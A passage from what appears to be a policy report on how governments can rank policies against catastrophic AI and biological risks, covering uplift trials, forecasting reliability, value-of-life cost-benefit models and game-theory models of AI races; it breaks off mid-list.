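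Written tests had suggested a larger effect. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, though the tasks were computer-based. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often fail to spot wrong answers and don't know what to ask next, and that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

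Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the wet lab results before they came out. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, but still expected AI to double the success rate.

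The trial also casts doubt on the earlier forecast that the yearly risk would rise to 1.5% once AI matched top virologists on the written test. The o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, years before most experts expected. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel later that year, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial. The two panels had different members and slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough. Even so, experts seem to have treated a high test score as a sign of practical help that AI did not yet provide.

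The trial is not a good guide to the models of late 2026. The models it tested are now more than a year old, its participants had little training, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, though it called this a cautious assumption. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to invent new ones.

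The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge. They also found that some of its calculations were off by a factor of ten or more, and that knowledgeable users caught these errors more often than others did. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from disease, graders could not reliably distinguish plans by general biologists who used the model from plans by specialists. This suggests that trained people now gain more from AI than the novices in the trial did.

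Such reports are hard to convert into a probability. MCNAIR, in an outside review, points out that Anthropic's judgement about new weapons depends mostly on human testers finding the model weak at strategy, original ideas and technical estimates. A minister cannot tell from a score of 2 out of 4 whether the yearly risk is 0.2% or 1%. The laboratory work in OpenAI's November 2026 tests of GPT-6.2 Astra was simulated, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Developers also report on models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic describes the remaining catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1 as low but not negligible, and says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer Fable to everyone because of strong safeguards.

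Repeating the trial with current models would therefore help in ranking policies. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to suppose that a new trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median forecast of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecast only roughly doubled, though the success rate was five times as high with AI, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and luck.

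### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argued that forecasters have no record of similar events to work from, as insurers do when they use millions of past crashes to estimate the chance of another. Forecasters also have no accepted theory, like the physics astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. They must therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing it as a number makes it look more precise than it is.

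A good record on ordinary questions may not be strong evidence of accuracy on rare ones. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%, they will get almost identical accuracy scores if it does not happen, and it might take centuries to find out which was right. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

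*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which Kapoor also co-wrote with many others, concluded that the evidence at that time did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. The novice trial partly supports that conclusion for the models of mid-2025.

One reply is to use ranges instead of single figures, which is more honest, but a range may be too wide to help. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts for a major outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial results and one another's answers. Evidence can therefore bring experts closer together on biological risk, where experiments can test some of the steps. The objection is stronger for extinction through loss of control, because there is no comparable trial.

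Another reply is to work out the break-even probability, the chance at which a policy becomes as good as the alternative. Suppose a government could spend the same effort on screening and model safeguards or on an ordinary health policy that saves 200 lives a year. In the scenario where AI helps half of non-experts, screening and safeguards save 850 lives a year if an epidemic kills 100,000 people. They are then the better choice if the chance of that scenario is above 24%. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million, the break-even probability is about 1%.

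Officials may find it easier to say whether a chance is above or below 1% than to estimate it exactly. If the break-even chance is 24%, reasonable people could disagree about whether the actual chance is higher or lower, and the calculation would not settle the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that it has only moved the disagreement. But officials would at least know that they need to study the likely death toll more closely, since it moves the break-even chance from 24% to 1%.

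Ranking policies also takes less precision than forecasting their effects, so rough estimates can still separate policies whose effects differ greatly. Suppose each estimate of lives saved has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, and the errors are independent and lognormal. If one policy appears to save ten times as many lives as another, it actually saves more about 76% of the time. If it appears to save a hundred times as many, this rises to 92%.

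Some errors also cancel out when policies address the same risk. Screening and vaccine stockpiles both reduce deaths from engineered epidemics, so if experts have overstated the chance of such an epidemic tenfold, they have overstated the benefits of both policies by about as much, and the ranking stays the same. The error does not cancel when a government compares an AI policy with road safety, because road deaths are well known and any exaggeration of the AI risk favors the AI policy in the ranking.

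### Why the top policy is usually overrated

Even if estimates are right on average, the top-ranked policy will usually turn out worse than estimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimiser's curse" in 2006. A policy can rank first because it is very good or because someone overestimated it, and often for both reasons.

Suppose three policies would each save exactly 10,000 lives, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation (typical size) of 5,000. On average, the highest of the three estimates is about 14,200. With ten such policies it is about 17,700, and with a hundred about 22,500. The policies are no better, but there are more chances for a large error to put one of them first. Governments choosing among hundreds of AI proposals therefore face the larger overestimates.

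Something similar has happened with government "nudges", such as reminder letters. In 2022, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that nudges in trials published in academic journals raised take-up of a service or benefit by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in the full records of two large American nudge units. They attributed most of the gap to journals being more likely to publish striking results.

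The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior, which is what one would expect of a policy of that type before seeing the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves:

adjusted estimate = prior average + weight × (estimate − prior average)

weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. In the earlier example, Policy A saves 5,000 lives for certain, and Policy B is estimated to save 20,000. Suppose comparable policies save 2,000 lives on average with a standard deviation of 4,000, and that the error in Policy B's estimate has a standard deviation of 12,000.

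- Policy A: no error, so the weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 5,000
- Policy B: weight = 16 million ÷ (16 million + 144 million) = 0.1, so the estimate becomes 2,000 + 0.1 × 18,000 = 3,800

Policy B looked four times better than Policy A before the correction and looks worse after it, but this result depends heavily on the prior, and a catastrophe policy can still come out ahead. If comparable policies varied three times as much, with a standard deviation of 12,000, the weight would be 0.5 and Policy B would save 11,000 lives, more than twice as many as Policy A. There are hardly any past results for AI policies that could help determine which prior is right.

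The shape of the prior also matters. Policies against catastrophes probably differ by powers of ten, so it may make more sense to apply the correction to the logarithm of lives saved. Suppose a typical policy saves 1,000 lives, give or take a factor of ten. Policy C has an estimate of 100,000 that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and Policy D has an estimate of 10,000 that is accurate to within a factor of about three. After the correction, the median is 2,500 lives for Policy C and 6,300 for Policy D, and the odds are about two to one that Policy D saves more. But expected loss depends on the means, which are about 21,000 for Policy C and 10,700 for Policy D. More than half of Policy C's expected benefit comes from a roughly 4% chance that it saves more than 100,000 people. A minister who ranks policies by expected lives saved would choose Policy C. That choice depends on how common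 such large successes are, which is the part of the prior with the least evidence.

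## Putting a value on preventing a catastrophe

A government can choose between two policies that cost the same by comparing how many lives each is expected to save. To decide how much to spend on either, it also needs to put a monetary value on saving a life. Economists have a standard method for this, and it supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The method is less helpful for deciding which AI policies to fund.

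### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That total is the value of a statistical life, which governments use in cost-benefit analysis to value each death averted by slightly reducing many people's risk. It is not the price of a particular person's life, since most people would pay everything they had to escape certain death but accept small risks every day to save time or money.

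The $14.2 million figure, for analyses with a base year of 2025, comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen with prices and incomes. Researchers estimate such values by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by observing choices such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies tend to rely on surveys. Surveys are open to the same scope neglect seen in the study of oiled birds.

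Governments also discount future benefits. A life saved in ten years counts for 51% as much as a life saved today at a yearly discount rate of 7%, 74% at 3% and 82% at 2%. In 2023 the White House budget office replaced its rates of 3% and 7% with a central rate of 2% (*Circular A-4*). It withdrew the new guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. Moving from 7% to 2% raises the value of a life saved in ten years by about 60%, even if the evidence about the danger hasn't changed.

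Using such values is a political choice. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the US Environmental Protection Agency will stop putting a money value on better health when it sets pollution limits and will count only the costs to industry.

The method also works best for small risks. Someone who would pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death would not necessarily pay $142,000 to avoid a 1% chance, since that is more than most people earn in a year.

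### A $400 billion package against three dangers

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. They propose a package of measures against all three dangers, including vaccines, disease monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They assume it would lower the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points, about 5% of the total.

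| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An American's chance of dying if the catastrophe happens | 5 billion deaths ÷ 9 billion people | 5/9 |
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value if the benefit came at once | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if it comes in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
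| Cost of the package | | under $400 billion |

The package's benefits exceed its cost by about $246 billion. Roughly 80% of those benefits, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even without counting people born later.

Most of these inputs are conservative. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. With the department's current figure of $14.2 million, the same calculation gives $1.31 trillion. The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think 0.5 points is a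 better estimate. With the $7 million figure, the package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points.

Up to $10 billion of the listed costs, or about 3%, is for AI safety and governance, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. Measures against biological threats account for $299.6 billion. The listed costs total $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion.

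Shulman and Thornley also do not divide the 0.1 points among the measures, so the package might pass because of the biological measures alone, even if the AI spending achieved nothing. They argue separately that the biological measures would be worth their cost just for preventing pandemics like Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. But the AI spending could also be the best value in the package. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.0015 points, or about one in 65,000. The calculation justifies a budget for preventing catastrophes, but it cannot be used to rank the AI policies that the budget might fund.

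Dividing the benefit would be difficult in any case, because policies against the same danger overlap. In Shulman and Thornley's example, an engineered germ has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and an outbreak of that size has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and monitoring wastewater for new germs would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only another 0.25. Officials who assessed the measures separately and added the results would overstate their combined benefit by a third.

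Some measures are too expensive for one country but worthwhile for several. Shulman and Thornley imagine one that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so a government that counted only American lives would not fund it alone. But only about 4% of the people it protects are American. If other countries paid half, the United States would get its $646 billion benefit for $500 billion. However, every country is safer whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

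### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of GDP should go towards preventing human extinction from AI. In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The person chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, and V is the value of life afterwards. The factor β discounts that value because it comes later. The person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending meets the first-order condition, which holds when one more dollar would do as much good in either use:

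u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is how far that dollar lowers the chance of extinction, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges the condition into a more practical form:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is in years of consumption. Jones's baseline makes these assumptions:

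- The chance of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption.
- The danger arrives in ten years.

The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk at random from between 0% and 2% and varying the other four assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the simulations. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in 33%.

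Spending nothing is best when:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

In this condition, ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to eliminate all of the removable risk. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would be 0.6 and the best level of spending would be zero, although the chance of extinction would still be 1%.

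A large risk can therefore get less money than a small one. Suppose one danger has a 5% chance of causing extinction but money can remove only a fiftieth of that risk, while another has a 0.5% chance and money can remove half. The first scores 0.6 and gets nothing, while the second scores 1.5 and gets 8.3% of GDP a year. A government that ranked these dangers by size alone would spend all its money on the one it could reduce least. A law or treaty may still be justified for a danger that gets no money, since it mainly takes political effort.

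Jones also varied how soon the danger arrives:

| Years until the danger | Spending per year | Total spending | Share of removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP | 0.8 years of GDP | 44% |
| 10 | 15.8% of GDP | 1.6 years of GDP | 67% |
| 20 | 10.2% of GDP | 2.0 years of GDP | 76% |

With less time, people should spend more each year, but they still spend less in total and remain in more danger. The model assumes that a dollar achieves the same amount however quickly the money is spent. In practice, a research budget that suddenly doubled would probably achieve less per dollar, because training researchers takes years.

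These percentages seem too high. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That lowers their chance of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life, so a selfish person would refuse to pay. This seems to happen because the model includes the safety gained from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one. Counting all ten years of lost consumption removes T from the condition for zero spending and lowers the baseline score from 3 to 0.3. The best level of spending is then zero, as it would be in most of the simulations.

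With the correction, 15.8% is the right answer for an extinction risk of about 10%, not 1%. Some experts put the risk that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The correction does not change the lesson about ranking or the finding that less time calls for more spending per year.

Spending could also be worthwhile at a 1% risk if it reduces risk more per dollar than Jones assumes. In his baseline, spending a year of US GDP (about $30 trillion) lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower their broader risk by 0.1 points, about 30 times as much per dollar. Neither figure was measured, so better evidence about what safety spending achieves could change the answer as much as better evidence about the size of the risk.

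In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year on reducing AI risk, about a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. Before discounting, ten years of this spending would pay for itself if it lowered each American's risk of death by about 0.03 percentage points. Jones leaves open how an AI race would affect this result.

### When several catastrophes are large at once

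Governments usually judge a project on its own costs and benefits. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this can go wrong when the projects are large compared with the economy. In their simplest case, two catastrophes will happen at a known date unless society pays to avert them. Each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later, and society would pay up to 40%. Both projects therefore pass a cost-benefit test.

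Martin and Pindyck measure welfare so that each further loss lowers it more as people get poorer. In this case welfare is −(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later), and values closer to zero are better.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society does best by averting only one of the two catastrophes, because people who have already given up 35% of their consumption would lose more from another cut of that size than they would gain from the extra protection.

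Picking the project with the highest benefit-cost ratio can also fail. In another of their examples, averting catastrophe X has a benefit of 8 and a cost of 0.4, a ratio of 20. Averting catastrophe Y has a benefit of 36 and a cost of 4, a ratio of only 9. In their model benefits add up but costs multiply, so they score each choice like this:

- Avert X: (1 + 8) ÷ 1.4 = 6.4
- Avert Y: (1 + 36) ÷ 5 = 7.4
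- Avert both: (1 + 8 + 36) ÷ (1.4 × 5) = 6.4

The best choice is to avert Y alone, although its ratio is less than half that of X.

Martin and Pindyck also applied the method to seven real dangers, using estimates they describe as rough. AI was not one of the seven. If society is moderately averse to risk, it should avert a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. If it is strongly averse, it should also avert a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. The ranking therefore depends partly on how much people dislike very bad outcomes, which can't be learned from forecasts of the dangers.

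These effects are important only when the total cost is large. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.13% of US GDP a year, too little to make Americans noticeably poorer, so the overlap between its policies matters much more. The effects would be important for a programme that took 8% or 16% of GDP, and might be for protection against pandemics. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, added deaths to their model and found that society should be willing to pay 10% or more of its annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

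Other dangers can also raise or lower the value of averting a particular one. In the example with two catastrophes, society would pay 40% to avert one of them, but only 33% if the other did not exist. The other catastrophe threatens to make people poorer, and poorer people value what they have left more highly. Other extinction risks lower the value of averting one from AI, because surviving AI is worth less if something else may kill everyone soon afterwards. Jones points out that the model could include these risks through the discount factor.

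### Future generations

The calculations so far give little or no weight to people who do not yet exist. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be far worse than eight billion deaths because it would also prevent all future lives. If a trillion people could live in the future and each counted as much as someone alive today, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation. At the US value of a statistical life, that would be worth $14.2 trillion, or almost half of annual US GDP.

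Shulman and Thornley object that acting on this argument would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. A government that took it seriously could raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, and pay people to live in sealed underground colonies for very small reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove that government. Many people also reject the argument's premise, because they do not think it is a great moral loss if possible people never exist.

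They suggest that longtermists should support ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. The most effective measures against extinction, such as AI safety research, already save enough present lives to pass a cost-benefit test, and they expect steeply diminishing returns from further spending. Measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, could be funded with whatever citizens were willing to give. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

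A longtermist could answer that this lets present voters decide what future people are worth, although future people can neither vote nor pay. The argument also depends heavily on the claim about diminishing returns, which is itself a judgement. But a government could avoid the extreme demands by limiting the total sacrifice, and still take future people into account when it decides how to spend the money. That would change the ranking. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that such a war permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. He puts the chance that AI does so at 10%. Giving future generations more weight therefore moves money from nuclear risks to AI.

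Giving future generations a moderate weight can have a large effect. When Jones added a single future generation, as large as the present population, the baseline spending rose from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Public opinion on this may also be easy to change. In a 2019 survey by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, 23% of people thought extinction was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences.

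### Tiny probabilities and fat tails

If a possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh everything else. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a mugger who has no weapon and instead offers the victim an enormous reward in return for his wallet. However unlikely the victim thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. A lobbyist could similarly tell a minister that a policy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion future lives. That works out to 1,000 expected lives saved, but nobody could check the probability or the number of future lives.

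Ministers could decide to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but the result would depend on how they divided up the risk. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000 and each of 1,000 laboratories has a one-in-20,000 chance of starting an epidemic. A government that looked at the laboratories separately would ignore them all, although together they have nearly a 5% chance of starting one. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that anyone who refuses to chase tiny chances of enormous gains must either sometimes pass up a vastly larger gain to avoid a slight increase in risk, or rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

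Most policies against AI risk do not depend on this dispute about tiny probabilities. Shulman and Thornley's package would lower each American's chance of death by more than five in 10,000. That is larger than the one-in-10,000 reductions that researchers often use to estimate the value of a statistical life, and governments already pay for smaller reductions. The objection is much stronger against a policy whose value comes almost entirely from a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting trillions of future people.

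A related problem arises when a risk has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss grows. Suppose a disaster that kills a million people has a 1% chance, and each tenfold increase in deaths halves the chance. Expected deaths are then 10,000 for the million-death disaster, 50,000 for one that kills ten million and 250,000 for one that kills 100 million. Most of the expected loss comes from the largest disasters, which experts know least about.

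The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change may have a fat tail, because scientists cannot rule out extreme warming. Under his assumptions, the expected loss is infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid it. Policies could not then be ranked, since any two with infinite value would tie. Martin and Pindyck's model breaks down in the same way if the tails of catastrophes are too fat, and the more averse people are to risk, the thinner the tails must be for the model to work.

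William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions. One is that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. If society would give up only a finite amount to avoid ruin, the expected loss is finite too. The loss from deaths among people now alive is also finite. If everyone in the United States died, the loss at $14.2 million per person would be about $4.7 quadrillion, which can still be used to rank policies.

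A ceiling solves the mathematical problem, but the ranking of policies then depends partly on how high the ceiling is. It is easy to set for present deaths but much harder for future generations or a permanent tyranny. Weitzman's warning still applies to any analysis that leaves out the extreme cases, as the British risk register does by using reasonable worst-case scenarios.

### Planning for the worst outcome

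When nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes, a government could choose the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a narrow version of this rule in *Laws of Fear* (2005). It applies only to potentially catastrophic risks with unknown probabilities, and governments must still consider what their precautions cost. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already requires states to take precautions to reduce the threat of extinction from AI, even though scientists do not agree on how likely it is.

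Precautions have worst outcomes too. Sunstein raised this objection to broader versions of the precautionary principle, which could require a government to reject both a technology and a ban on it. Slowing down AI might delay cures for disease or help a more reckless rival take the lead. Sunstein's limits partly answer the objection, because extinction is worse than a delayed cure, but they help less if the rival could also cause extinction.

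The rule also cannot rank most AI policies. Safety tests, DNA screening and treaties may all make extinction less likely, but none makes it impossible. The worst outcome is the same under each, so they all tie. Druzin and colleagues' duty to act likewise doesn't rank the many policies a government could use to meet it.

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that avoids the tie. A government calculates each policy's expected loss using the most pessimistic probability it considers plausible, then picks the policy with the smallest loss. Suppose Policy A halves an ordinary harm, and Policy B removes 2% of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The chance of the catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.25% to 4%.

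| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected deaths with Policy A | Expected deaths with Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 255,000 | 255,000 |
| 4% | 4,005,000 | 3,930,000 |

The policies tie at the low end of the range, but the rule uses the high end, where Policy B leads by 75,000 lives. The rule makes sense for a government that would much rather overspend than be caught unprepared. However, it gives great influence to whoever supplies the highest estimate. Ministers who adopted the rule would need to agree on what counts as a plausible estimate before they saw which policy it favoured.

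## Whether a larger shared danger slows a race

Governments might race less as the danger from AI grows, because a disaster that killed everyone would also kill the people who caused it. Researchers have tested this idea with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and their models give different results. In several, a large enough danger gives each state a selfish reason to slow down, while in another the size of the danger deters nobody. This affects the ranking of policies, since a safety rule that slows one country keeps more of its benefit if fear of disaster also slows that country's rivals.

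### Teams that give up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of this race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so more caution means an equal loss of speed. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works safely, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

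A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. With an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Close races are the most dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, know each other's capabilities, and are 0.2 apart in capability. The follower can win only by setting its safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. Since it gets nothing from losing, it will do this whenever the leader's safety level is above 0.2. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay in front, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, it could keep its safety level at 0.8.

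Information about capabilities can also raise the danger. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and two teams that know they are close in capability lead each other to reduce safety. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, have less reason to take risks or reduce safety.

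The model always gives a disaster a value of 0, so it can represent a larger disaster only as lower enmity. Enmity is 0.5 if a disaster is twice as far below winning as losing is, and 0.1 if it is ten times as far below. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 23% in the first case and to 5% in the second. A larger danger makes these teams more careful because a follower that wins by cutting safety has more to lose.

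### From a prisoner's dilemma to a problem of trust

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result for two countries. Each country chooses between careful and accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Both countries lose c if either accelerates.

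Accelerating against a careful rival gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, so that the gain is 2. The country's expected payoffs are then:

| Cost of the danger | Country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Careful | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When the cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5, although both would get 6 if they were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 3, a country does better to be careful if its rival is careful, and to accelerate if its rival accelerates. This is a coordination game, and the countries can settle into both being careful or both accelerating. A country no longer gains by accelerating when its rival is careful, but it still needs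 to trust that its rival will be careful.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them develops the technology. Careful development is then easier to sustain if it earns well in the meantime and the technology is unlikely to arrive in any one round. Suppose accelerating against a careful rival would still bring a net gain of 1 once the technology arrives. Careful development then has to earn at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating does if the chance of arrival is 10% a round, and at least 1 more if the chance is 50%. That may be hard to achieve, since faster progress usually brings in more money.

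Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. The answer in their model depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap between the states
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- the cost of uncontrolled AI, as a multiple of the value of winning safely
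- technological uncertainty, or doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take

Roussel and colleagues give a state that races and wins a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and a state that pauses and wins no chance. They base the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those answers are about advanced AI in general and do not compare racing with pausing, so the 15% is closer to an assumption than a measurement.

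The model has four possible outcomes, which the paper calls "worlds". Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and uncertainty is low. By the paper's formulas, both states race if the harm from uncontrolled AI is below about 1.6 times the value of winning ("Preemption"). Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state will pause if the other pauses and race if the other races ("Trust"). Above 8.9 times, each will pause even if the other races ("Safe Harmony"). The fourth world, "Subversion", occurs only when one state is clearly ahead. If that state would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice, it pauses while the weaker state races to overtake it, provided the harm is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of winning.

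These thresholds are low. Most people would probably say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning an AI race is good, and by this model a state that agreed should pause whatever its rival did. But this result depends on an odd feature of the model: a state can pause and still win. A state that pauses against an equally capable racer wins 18% of the time, and its AI is then perfectly safe, so pausing lowers the overall risk from 15% to about 12.3%. If a pausing state never won, the risk would stay at 15%, and the harm from a disaster would give it no reason to pause.

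### A leader that can lower the risk for everyone

A leader's pause can also lower the risk to both sides by letting safety research catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger until the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster that would end both companies' profits could happen at any time, and it becomes no less likely as the gap grows. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

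Suppose racing raises a company's profits by 20% a year, a rival's racing lowers them by 10%, and safety research advances half as fast as AI does when a company races. For simplicity, suppose also that the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research.

- If the yearly risk is below 5%, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace.
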